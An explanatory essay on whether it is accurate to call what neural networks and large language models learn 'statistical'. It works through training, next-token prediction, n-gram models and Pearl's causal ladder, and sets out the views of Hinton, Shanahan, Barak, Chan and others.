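# Is it misleading to call what neural networks learn "statistical"?

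## What does a neural network learn, and why is the word "statistical" disputed?

A neural network is a computing system that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognize objects in photographs, transcribe speech and, as large language models, write the responses of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who explain these assistants to the public often call them statistical. They usually mean that the assistants reproduce patterns in the text they learned from, and often also that the assistants do nothing deeper. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that some scientists still call the whole thing "just a statistical trick". Other researchers who know the systems well consider "statistical" the accurate word.

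### Weights and activations

A network consists of many small units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2025 conversation with the podcast host Yascha Mounk, Hinton gives the example of a unit that detects a short vertical edge in a gray image, where three bright pixels have three dark ones to their right. The unit needs large positive weights on the left-hand pixels and large negative weights on the right-hand ones. With weights of +1 and −1, and brightness running from 0 to 1, a sharp edge gives 3 and a uniformly bright patch gives 3 − 3 = 0. The unit's output, called its activation, changes from image to image, while its weights stay the same.

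Later layers combine the results of earlier ones. Two rows of edges that meet at a point may be a beak, a ring of edges may be an eye, and a beak and an eye in the right relative position are decent evidence of a bird's head. A feature is a pattern of activation that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as an edge or a beak.

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a bird a 55% chance of showing a bird. An algorithm called backpropagation takes the discrepancy between 55% and 100%, sends it backward through the layers, and works out for every weight at once whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the answer. Each weight then moves a tiny amount, and the output might rise to 55.001%. Hinton says testing the weights one at a time would also work eventually, but in a network with a billion connections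 it would take about a billion times as long. Current language models are far bigger. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up "echidna". A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a hypothetical model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

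Image recognition long depended on people who labeled pictures one by one. Text needs no such labor, because the document itself contains the right answer, namely whatever token the writer put next. Training compares the model's probabilities with that token and computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Say the document goes on "all the". The model gave "all" 0.44, so the loss on that token is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. With "all" now part of the context, the model in the textbook's example gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The average over the two tokens is 0.54. Had the writer put "that" in place of "all", the first loss would have been 2.53. In general, for a text of *n* tokens,

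loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

and training changes the weights, step by step, so as to bring this number down. It cannot reach zero on ordinary text, since people could have continued most sentences in more than one way.

The loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, not on how the network computed that probability. A table lookup and a long chain of reasoning would have the same loss if they produced the same probability, and much of the disagreement about the word "statistical" stems from this.

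Almost all large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each of which updates all of them. Within each block, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at the current one. Jurafsky and Martin point to attention components that connect a second mention of a person to the first, such as "her" to "she" in "she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home". After the last block, the vector at the final position serves as a summary of the whole context. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how the model then compares this summary with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to get one score per token, and converts the scores into probabilities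 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Contexts that tend to continue in similar ways end up with similar summaries, so the network, unlike a lookup table, can apply what it learned from one context to contexts that were not in its training data.

To write text, the system chooses a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. The weights do not change while this happens. A prompt alters only the context and the activations, so whatever the model picks up from it is lost when the conversation ends.

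### Two stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict text, as just described, from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. Williamson follows a small transformer as it trains on Shakespeare, using the prompt "To be or not". After 200 training steps, the continuation looks like random letters. After 1,000, it contains English words and a speaker's name in capitals, and after 2,400 it is a passable imitation of the plays.

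A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, which is often unhelpful. Jurafsky and Martin report that an early model, when given "Translate to French: The small dog", produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers deal with this partly by training the model to predict more text, this time instructions paired with good responses.

The second main stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces whole responses, some process scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or it can come from an automatic check for mathematics and other tasks with a clear right answer. The model is now trained to produce whatever scores well, rather than to predict what somebody wrote, as in pretraining. A correct solution scores well even if no document contains it.

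### Shanahan's distribution and Hinton's features

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, gives one of the clearest statements of the statistical description. It defines large language models as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in the vast public body of human text. "Generative" means that one can draw samples from them. On Shanahan's account, a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to follow that sequence, given how words are distributed in the corpus, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply. "The Shire" is a good reply to "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" for the same reason. Shanahan argues that the model does the same thing in both cases, even though the first reply is a fact about the world and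 the second a fact about a novel.

Shanahan wanted to discourage readers from applying words like "knows" and "believes" to chatbots as freely as they do to people. His definition covers only the bare network that maps tokens to probabilities. He treats the assistant that developers build around it as a different thing that we may have to describe differently.

Shanahan calls the distribution "unimaginably complex" and rejects the idea that a model cuts and pastes fragments of its training text. He thinks it plausible that a large model acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. His example is a prompt that pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", and then offers "crick, crack"; the most likely continuation is "cruck". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he wrote with a co-author, repeats the phrase about the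 statistical distribution of tokens, and a little later adds that current models are "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'". "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive label for systems that string words together without regard to meaning.

His account of reinforcement learning looks weaker now. He held that a model trained on human preferences still models the distribution of human language, slightly skewed, so that it predicts which words are likely to come next among those that raters would approve of. This fits training on raters' preferences reasonably well, but it fits less well when the reward comes from checking a sum or a proof, because no rater's approval is involved.

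Hinton objects to what the word "statistics" brings to mind. He told Mounk that old autocomplete could keep a big table of phrases. Given "fish and", it would find in the table that "fish and chips" occurred a lot, and predict "chips". N-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences, work similarly. Hinton calls the table method "simple co-occurrence statistics" and says it is "not at all how these neural nets work".

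Hinton's most compact statement of his alternative comes from a 2024 conference talk, which Buntz (2024) reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*. In his account, the network converts words into features, the features interact across the layers, and the resulting features predict the features of the next word. In the interview with Mounk, Hinton says the features of "cat" might include being animate, hairy, about the size of a breadbox, and possibly domestic. "Dog" shares many of them. Such a network can therefore treat a sentence about a dog much as it treats one about a cat, even if the exact wording is new to it, whereas a table of phrases can't be used for a phrase it doesn't contain. Hinton traces the idea to a tiny model he built in 1985, with around 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, which learned features for words to predict the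 next one.

Bergstrom and West do hold the view that this argument opposes. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson in their online course about language models, they tell students that these models are fundamentally autocomplete systems like the one on a phone, vastly more powerful but similar in principle. The "fish and chips" argument doesn't work well against Shanahan, who never supposed that there was a table of phrases. He and Hinton agree that the network predicts the next token and that it does not do so by looking up phrases. Their descriptions could both be correct, because Shanahan is describing what goes in and what comes out, while Hinton is describing the machinery in between. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) note in *Large Language Models* that the mathematics of training is fairly simple, yet it "yields a complex algorithmic structure". Interviews cannot settle whether that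 structure really consists of interacting features of the kind Hinton lists, so researchers have to find out by measuring activations.

### What the dispute runs together

Arguments over whether language models are "statistical" usually involve three questions: whether the description is true, what people infer from it (for example, that a model cannot reason, has no concepts, or will fail on anything unfamiliar), and whether those inferences hold. Someone can accept the description and reject the inferences, as Hinton nearly does. Speaking to CBS News (2023) in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, he granted that the models are "just trying to predict the next word" but called it crazy to conclude that they are therefore not intelligent.

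Shanahan infers that the internal mechanisms of the bare model, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Aboulalaâ similarly says that no term in the training objective refers to the world and that nothing represents whether a generated statement is correct. This is plainly true of the loss formula, as anyone can check by reading it. Extending it to the trained network is a much bigger claim, because the formula leaves open what the network computes on the way to its probabilities.

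Hinton makes the opposite inference, which needs just as much support. He argues that predicting the next word really accurately requires understanding the sentence. Williamson compares two passages that bear on this. The first, the opening of a 1909 book about algebra, concerns a monkey named Genius, and a reader can only make a reasonable guess at the next word. Cases like this make prediction look like a statistical game. In the second, from a proof in Robin Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*, the next token is the symbol for a point, and a reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can be nearly certain which point it is. So excellent prediction sometimes requires more than a sense of which words are common. But a particular network may not meet that requirement, or may not meet it the way a geometer would. Hinton's demonstration for CBS was a riddle about a house with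 white, blue and yellow rooms, whose yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4 correctly advised repainting only the blue rooms, but one right answer is weak evidence about the process that produced it.

A true description can also mislead, as Shanahan's paper shows. He had denied that a bare language model has any real knowledge, because sequence prediction is "all it does, at a fundamental level". Some readers concluded that chatbots are merely predictors and could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replied that he hadn't meant this, and that he hadn't used words like "just" and "really" to make a metaphysical claim. He kept the description, but wished he had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it.

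## In which senses of the word is a neural network statistical?

Shanahan came to regret the phrase "reduced to", but the word "statistical" causes at least as much confusion, because people arguing about language models use it in at least five senses to make different claims.

| Meaning of "statistical" | Is it true of a modern language model? | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Training fitted it to a sample | Yes | Its behavior depends on its data, but the fitted result can be any kind of computation |
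| It outputs probabilities | Yes | One can sample from it and measure its uncertainty, but how it computes the probabilities stays open |
| What it learned is a statistic, meaning any function of the data | Yes, if one counts the random numbers used in training | Almost nothing |
| What it learned is a set of frequencies or correlations | Partly at most, and only experiments can tell | It should do badly wherever the counts in its training data give no guidance |
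| What it learned is definable from a distribution of observed variables, and so is not causal | Roughly true after pretraining if the variables are tokens, doubtful if they are the things the text describes | It cannot give the effects of interventions without further information, but it can still follow exact rules |

Suppose two systems learn to add from the same 5,000 examples, half of the 10,000 possible additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One stores every example in a table, along with how often each answer occurred. The other learns weights that add the digits and carry the one. If the examples don't include 17 + 25, the table has no entry for it, but the second system still gives 42. Yet most meanings of "statistical" apply equally to both systems.

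### Samples, probabilities and functions of the data

The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, defines a statistical model as a mathematical model "modified or trained by the input of data points", and adds that such models are often but not always probabilistic. By this definition, the table, the adder and every trained network are statistical models. So is a straight line fitted to two thermometer readings, 0°C = 32°F and 100°C = 212°F. That line, F = 1.8C + 32, is the exact conversion, so it also holds for temperatures that nobody measured.

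In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025), the statistician Weijie Su calls language models "inherently statistical models" because they depend heavily on data and generate text at random. The dependence on data is real and important. Su points out that models trained on a larger share of code tend to program better, and that developers who publish a model's weights almost never disclose its training data. But he also notes in a footnote that transformers can learn entire algorithms for statistical problems. Training on data may therefore produce an algorithm in the weights.

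Su also argues that these systems are too complex to analyze from first principles, so researchers need statistics to study them, much as biologists do. He is probably right that they need it, but this is a point about the researchers' methods. It doesn't show that the networks themselves work by statistics, just as doctors' use of statistics to study the liver doesn't show that the liver does.

The claim about probabilities has a precise form. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020) gives the standard definition of a statistical model, a family of probability distributions with one distribution P_θ for each value of a parameter θ. In a language model, θ is the full list of weights, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

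P_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) = p_θ(x₁) × p_θ(x₂ | x₁) × … × p_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model fits this definition exactly. A pocket calculator also fits it, if one treats the calculator as assigning a probability of 1 to the answer it displays and 0 to every other answer. The same work criticizes the definition for reducing statistical models to black boxes that turn parameters into distributions. Statisticians seem to see no conflict between probabilities and complex structure. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes language models as assigning probabilities to upcoming words, and also credits them with capturing patterns that were "classically the province of syntax, semantics, and logic".

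Developers can use the randomness that Su stresses to mark text as machine-made, by steering the random choices in a way that a later test can detect. But the randomness enters only after the network has calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens. If the system always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, its output becomes predictable, while the network's weights and calculations stay the same. Random output is therefore weak evidence about how the network works.

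The textbook sense of "statistic" is broader still, covering anything calculated from a sample. For the sample 2, 4, 4, 10, the mean (5), the number of fours (2) and the remainder when the total is divided by 7 (6) are all statistics. The weights of a trained network are calculated from the training text, but the calculation is much longer and also uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Some statistics take a lot of computation, including many sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that keep everything useful for prediction. Someone who knows only that a system learned "a statistic" can't tell whether it learned the table or the adder.

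### The claim about frequencies

To say that a network has learned frequencies or correlations is to say something about the content of its weights, and it could easily be false. In its simplest form, the claim is that the network stores, or does something equivalent to storing, ratios such as

(times this token followed this context) / (times this context occurred)

This describes the table but not the adder. Given the frequencies for every possible pair of numbers, anyone could read the rule of addition off them, since 42 would follow "17 + 25" every time. The claim therefore has content only if it concerns frequencies in the training data, which cover only some pairs. Examples held out of training then help to tell the two systems apart. Researchers have run such tests on small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

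A table of phrases is the crudest form a statistical network could take. A network could also handle new sentences by combining many weak correlations between words, without anything one would call a rule. Shanahan and Hinton both reject the phrase table, but that does not rule out this possibility. A single network may also use memorized frequencies for common phrases and something closer to a procedure elsewhere.

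### Barak's student

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, thinks that the theory of fitting models to data often makes wrong predictions about how neural networks behave. In a textbook case, a statistician has data of the form y = f(x) + noise and looks for a function with small errors on the sample, hoping that its errors on new data will be small too. Barak grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning are nearly identical to this, but he finds a student learning calculus from exercises a better model of how networks behave.

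Barak argues that networks trained on unlabeled data, as language models are in pretraining, behave more like a student learning math than like a model that a statistician fits to data. A statistician expects diminishing returns from more data. If *n* examples gave 90% accuracy, reaching 95% takes roughly another 3*n*, because the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the error. Mixing data from different sources also makes the fit harder. But a student who does both algebra and calculus problems gets no worse at calculus, and may find that something learned in one subject helps in the other. Barak argues that diverse data likewise improves these networks, and that what they learn is useful for other tasks.

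Barak's best evidence comes from an experiment that combined parts of two image networks. He and two colleagues attached the first layers of a network trained without labels to the last layers of one trained with labels, and the combined network lost little accuracy. Two quite different loss functions had apparently led to compatible features, which one would not guess from their formulas. Barak also cites abrupt improvements in Google's PaLM models as they grew, but this evidence is thin, as he notes, because there were only three model sizes.

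Barak also gives an example of experts misled by the statistical picture. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that neural networks were largely inadequate for hard problems of perception, and that people would have to build in the important properties by hand. They relied on the bias-variance trade-off, the principle that a more flexible model needs more data to fit reliably. The principle is mathematically sound, and training does fit networks to data, but Barak calls the conclusion "completely wrong". He is criticizing classical textbook statistics, since many statisticians now study deep learning with newer methods. He also considers the student comparison "hardly perfect", and suspects that no single theory will cover everything that networks learn.

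### Pearl's line between statistical and causal

Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who received the 2011 Turing Award largely for his work on probabilistic reasoning, uses the word more precisely than most people in this dispute. In his 2001 paper *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*, he calls a concept statistical if it can be defined in terms of a distribution of observed variables, as correlation, regression and conditional independence can. A causal concept concerns changes in variables and cannot be defined from the distribution alone. Pearl's examples include intervention, confounding and explanation.

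Pearl explained the difference with a barometer in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm comes on 20% of days and the needle drops beforehand on exactly those days. The probability of a storm given a low needle, P(storm | low), is then 1. If somebody instead pushes the needle down by hand on randomly chosen days, the probability of a storm, which Pearl writes as P(storm | do(low)), is 0.2, because the needle has no effect on the weather. In an imaginary world where barometers caused storms, the daily records could be the same, but P(storm | do(low)) would be 1, so nobody could distinguish the two worlds by collecting more records of the same kind.

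*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The first level, association, covers what one observation suggests about another, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste also buy floss. The second, intervention, covers what will happen if we do something, such as double the price. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin. Answering a question on any level requires information from that level or a higher one.

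By this definition the adder is statistical. If X and Y are the two numbers and Z is the answer, then P(Z = x + y | X = x, Y = y) = 1, which is a fact about the distribution of three observed variables. Pearl told Quanta that algebra is symmetric and cannot express that one thing causes another, even when the relationship is deterministic. The equation Z = X + Y does not specify which quantity would change if somebody altered another. A network could therefore do flawless arithmetic while remaining at the level of association. Pearl's "statistical" means neither approximate nor based on counting, so people who cite him to show that networks only make rough guesses from frequencies are using the word in a different sense.

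In the same interview, Pearl made the charge he is best known for among AI researchers, that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. But he argued that systems trained on observations cannot reach the higher levels of the ladder. In the 2019 article he added that a cleverer training objective would not help, because a system stays at the bottom level as long as it optimizes some property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside them.

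### Text that reports experiments

This argument assumes that the data contain only observations. That is true of daily barometer readings, but a library may also include reports of interventions, such as "we pushed the needle down and no storm came". To a language model, this sentence is also a string of tokens with some probability, like any other. Whether the model is statistical in Pearl's sense therefore depends on which variables one means. A model trained only to predict text has learned from a distribution over tokens, but those tokens carry information about needles and storms from the higher levels.

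In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how much a system can learn from such data. They built small worlds with five variables, A to E, and drew new cause-and-effect links for each episode. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see the effects, then used what it had found to maximize a target variable. A transformer-based agent learned only by imitating records of the expert. D never influenced E in those records. The researchers then put the agent into worlds where D strongly influenced E, let it run its own experiments, and told it to maximize E. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations.

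The agent was trained to give a high probability to the expert's next action, which is as associational an objective as next-token prediction, but it learned a procedure for finding causes. This doesn't contradict Pearl's mathematics, because the records it learned from contained interventions, and it had to intervene for itself during the test. It does show that a system can learn only passively and still have more than correlations to work with.

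The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on next-token prediction. The researchers described objects in words and let the model choose experiments to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the correct object. The four worked examples in its prompt involved only two of these properties, but Chinchilla also succeeded with the third if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. Without these, it failed. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best, and all the worlds were tiny, so the result shows that a model can use such a strategy but not that models usually do.

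Zečević et al., in *Causal Parrots*, defend a view closer to Pearl's original one. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it has learned correlations between causal facts stated in its training text and is reciting them. This is very plausible for a question such as whether smoking causes cancer. It is a poor explanation of an agent that discovers and uses a causal link that appears in none of its training records, although that agent was not a language model.

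Pearl changed part of his view. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie 2023), an interview with his co-author, he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not considered that the training text might itself contain causal information. He had asked it whether a prisoner would have survived a firing squad if one of the two soldiers had not fired. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the other soldier's shot would still have killed him, and Pearl gave it an A+. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text". In a later conversation, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that language models do not violate the ladder, because they read "assumptions-laden world models" that people wrote. The two remarks are compatible, because the mathematics still stands and Pearl revised only his view of what the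 data contain.

Pearl did not concede that the models understand causes. In 2023 he said that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would not carry the firing-squad answer over to a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He described no test of this claim, which was about a system from 2023. In the later conversation he proposed giving a model raw data on patients and smoking, letting it order experiments, and seeing whether it could work as a scientist without having read what people wrote. He thought that models could not. This test would help establish where a model's causal knowledge comes from. But borrowed knowledge need not be mere correlation, since a medical student who learned from a textbook that bacteria cause cholera still has a causal belief. Wu and Yu draw a similar distinction in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, where they hold that language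 models refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that his theory of causation keeps its value.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The agents in the five-variable worlds learned only by imitation. Today's assistants also learn by trial and error. In *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, Stephanie Chan (2025) argues that this makes the old description untrue. Chan, who worked on the study with Lampinen, notes that xAI used half of Grok 4's training compute for reinforcement learning. Models trained this way, she writes, pursue goals, explore sequences of actions that never occurred in the pretraining data, and receive feedback with consequences. She accepts that, compared with people, they still lack grounding in the world in fundamental ways.

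Her argument works well against the idea that a model is fitted only to a distribution of text. Suppose people write the wrong answer to a sum 30% of the time. A perfect predictor of human text would give the wrong answers a combined probability of 30%. Training that rewards correct answers pushes that figure toward zero. The model still outputs probabilities, but they are no longer estimates of what a writer would put next.

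Chan also writes that such models are "not just learning statistics", and this is harder to accept. Let R(x) be the score that a response x receives. Training looks for weights that make the expected reward large:

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(x) R(x), summed over all possible responses x

There are too many possible responses to add up, so the training program draws a sample. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and a checker gives two of the answers a score of 1 and the rest 0. The estimate of the expected reward is 2/8, or 0.25. A common method then adjusts the weights to make each response more or less probable according to how far its score is from that average, which is +0.75 for the two correct answers and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. Estimating an average from a random sample is a standard statistical procedure, but this is "statistical" only in the permissive sense that applies to both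 the table and the adder. The average would be 0.25 whether the two correct answers came from a sound method or from lucky guesses.

When the scores come from people who compare pairs of answers, developers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which Su mentions as an example of statistics at work in training. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

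exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. Developers fit the scores to raters' choices and then use the scores as the reward when training the assistant. This fits the assistant indirectly to what people say they prefer.

Automatic checks, such as running the code that an assistant has written, matter for the causal sense of the word. The model's response is an intervention, which Pearl would write with a "do", and the average reward after a given response measures its effect. Pearl's warning that the objective makes no difference applied to systems with no reference to the world outside their data, but these checks provide one. When Mackenzie asked about reinforcement learning, Pearl agreed that it supplies data on interventions and placed it at "level one and three-fourths". He did not place it at level two because a program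 that has tried two chess moves can infer nothing about a third, and cannot predict the effect of combining two actions that it has only tried separately. That is true of a program that keeps a table of average results for each move. A network that has learned features of chess positions can give a sensible estimate for a move it has never tried, though how reliable such estimates are depends on which features it learned.

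## How does a model built on frequency counts work, and how closely does it match a language model?

For decades before neural networks took over, engineers used n-gram models, which really do predict by counting, as people often suppose ChatGPT does.

### A trigram model of three sentences

Take a training text that consists of three sentences:

- the cat sat on the mat
- the cat slept on the mat
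- the dog sat on the rug

A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. It estimates the probability of a word *t* as a ratio of counts:

P(t | context) = count(context, t) / count(context)

In the training text, "on the" occurs three times, twice before "mat" and once before "rug", so after "on the" the model assigns "mat" a probability of 2/3 and "rug" 1/3. Training consists only of filling in a table of such counts, yet the model can produce a new sentence. After "the dog", it produces "sat on the rug" with probability 1/3, which repeats a training sentence, and "sat on the mat" with probability 2/3, which makes a sentence that was not in the training text. Producing new sentences is therefore poor evidence that a system does more than count.

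"Slept" never came after "the dog" in training, so the model gives it a probability of 0 there, and the loss on any text containing "the dog slept" is infinite. The formula for the word after "dog slept" also gives 0/0, because "dog slept" never occurred as a context.

The model handles the missing context by backing off. It drops the oldest word and looks up "slept" alone, which occurred once, followed by "on". In an example from *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), the corpus doesn't contain "Sherlock Holmes", so the model uses the words that followed "Holmes". If "Holmes" is missing too, it uses the overall frequency of each word.

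Smoothing deals with the zeros by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. One method, absolute discounting, subtracts a fixed amount *d* from every count and shares out the freed probability according to the next shorter context. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) sets *d* = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different sequences that occur exactly once and exactly twice. In the three sentences, eight trigrams occur once and two occur twice, so *d* is 8/12, or 2/3. For word pairs, *d* is 1/2. "Slept" makes up 1 of the 18 words, so its probability after "the dog" rises from 0 to 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/18 = 1/54, and the probability of "sat" falls from 1 to about 0.70.

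Smoothing removes the zeros but doesn't improve the model much. "Mat" is twice as common as "slept", so the smoothed model gives "the dog mat" twice the probability of "the dog slept". The table doesn't record that dogs and cats do similar things. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, argues that frequency of use is the main organizing principle of language and that the success of language models proves it. But even he attributes that success to learned vectors that place similar words close together, much as Hinton does.

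### Why nobody can fill in the whole table

An obvious remedy is to use longer contexts and more text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible contexts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three, several times the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3.1 learned from. For a context of 1,000 tokens, which is only a page or two, the number is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

Almost any passage of that length is new, and the ratio of counts is 0/0.

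*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares counting with a better strategy for learning artificial languages built from phrases within phrases. A learner that counts contexts needs exponentially more text as the contexts get longer, while one that uses the hidden phrase structure needs far less. The learner isn't told the structure, but an ideal learner could reconstruct it from correlations between tokens. So a system may start from correlations and end up learning something other than a list of them.

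In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) counted phrases without storing a table of counts. Such a table would take up 28 terabytes for the five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They instead sorted all the positions in their corpora by the text that begins there, as in an alphabetical index. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can count a phrase of any length by finding its first and last occurrences. The count takes a fraction of a second even with 5 trillion tokens of text. To predict the next token, the system finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and counts the tokens that followed it there.

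To test this method, the team used 360 billion tokens of training text, after removing documents that overlapped with the test documents. The system gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a conventional n-gram model. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, the figure was over 75%. It was good at finishing long words and stock phrases, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but not very good at recalling facts, for instance when producing the first token of a name.

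The team then averaged these predictions with those of neural language models. This reduced perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by up to 73% compared with the neural model alone, and it improved predictions even for a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. Where Llama 2 predicted very badly, the predictions from counts were still right more than 20% of the time. A network that already contained all these counts would have gained little from adding them, although part of the gain may come from documents that Llama 2 never trained on.

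### A Markov model in form

Transformers also have a limit on how much text they can take into account. Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023, updated 2026), points out that this makes them finite-order Markov models. In a Markov model of order *k*, the next token depends only on the last *k* tokens:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ)

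A Markov model of order k predicts the next token from only the previous k tokens. The trigram model has order 2, and a transformer that accepts 1,000 tokens has order 1,000. Shalizi, a statistician, is right that both are Markov models, and there are simple sources of tokens that no finite-order Markov model can reproduce exactly. But the definition restricts only which tokens may affect the prediction, not how they affect it. A program that adds numbers by carrying digits is also a Markov model of order 1,000, as long as its sums fit into 1,000 tokens.

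In principle, one could write any such program as a table with a row for every context. The transformer's table would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows, while even Llama 3.1 405B has only about 4 × 10¹¹ weights. The network can't store that many rows, so it has to calculate each one when its context comes up.

Shalizi guesses that the network does "some sort of complicated implicit smoothing across contexts". A Markov model estimated directly from counts would often encounter contexts that never occurred in its training data, so the network must use information from other contexts. He also shows that attention, the operation that mixes information between positions, is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical technique from 1964. Kernel smoothing takes a weighted average in which more similar items get more weight. If two earlier items have values of 10 and 2, and similarities to the current item of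 3 and 1, the result is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8.

This is a real link between transformers and statistics, but "smoothing" explains little without saying which contexts count as similar. The trigram model treats contexts as similar if they end in the same word, while a transformer learns which contexts to treat as similar during training. If it learned to treat addition problems as similar whenever they had the same answer, smoothing across them would amount to doing addition. Shalizi notes that people have long tried Markov models of language, with many ways of pooling contexts, and that as far as he knows nobody came close to what current models achieve.

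### Nguyen's rules

A network that doesn't store counts might still make much the same predictions as a model that does. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind measured this for two small transformers in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024). One had 160 million weights and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The other had 1.4 billion weights and learned from Wikipedia.

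Nguyen made prediction rules using counts from the same training text. Each rule covers up to seven tokens of context and keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", one rule uses counts of what followed that exact phrase, another what followed "the dog", and a third what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". Wildcards make the rules more flexible than backing off. In the three sentences about cats and dogs, "the dog slept" never occurs, but "the", any word, "slept" matches "the cat slept" and correctly gives "on". The combinations come to several hundred rules.

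For each position in a sample of held-out text, Nguyen compared the transformer's probabilities with those of every rule and selected the closest rule. He then checked whether that rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same token.

| Rules, using up to seven tokens of context | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard, closest rule selected each time | 79% | 68% |
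| Keep or drop, closest rule selected each time | 71% | 59% |
| Keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens, closest length selected each time | 65% | 53% |
| Backing off, with no selection | 57% | 44% |

Only backing off predicts the next word without using the transformer's prediction. In the other rows, Nguyen had to know the transformer's prediction before he could say which rule matched it. With many rules to choose from, one could come very close by chance.

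Nguyen notes that with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, agreement would reach 100% and be meaningless. He therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. With the full set of rules, the average was 27% for TinyStories and 39% for Wikipedia, compared with 47% and 60% for backing off. The richer rules fit better, but they are still a rough approximation.

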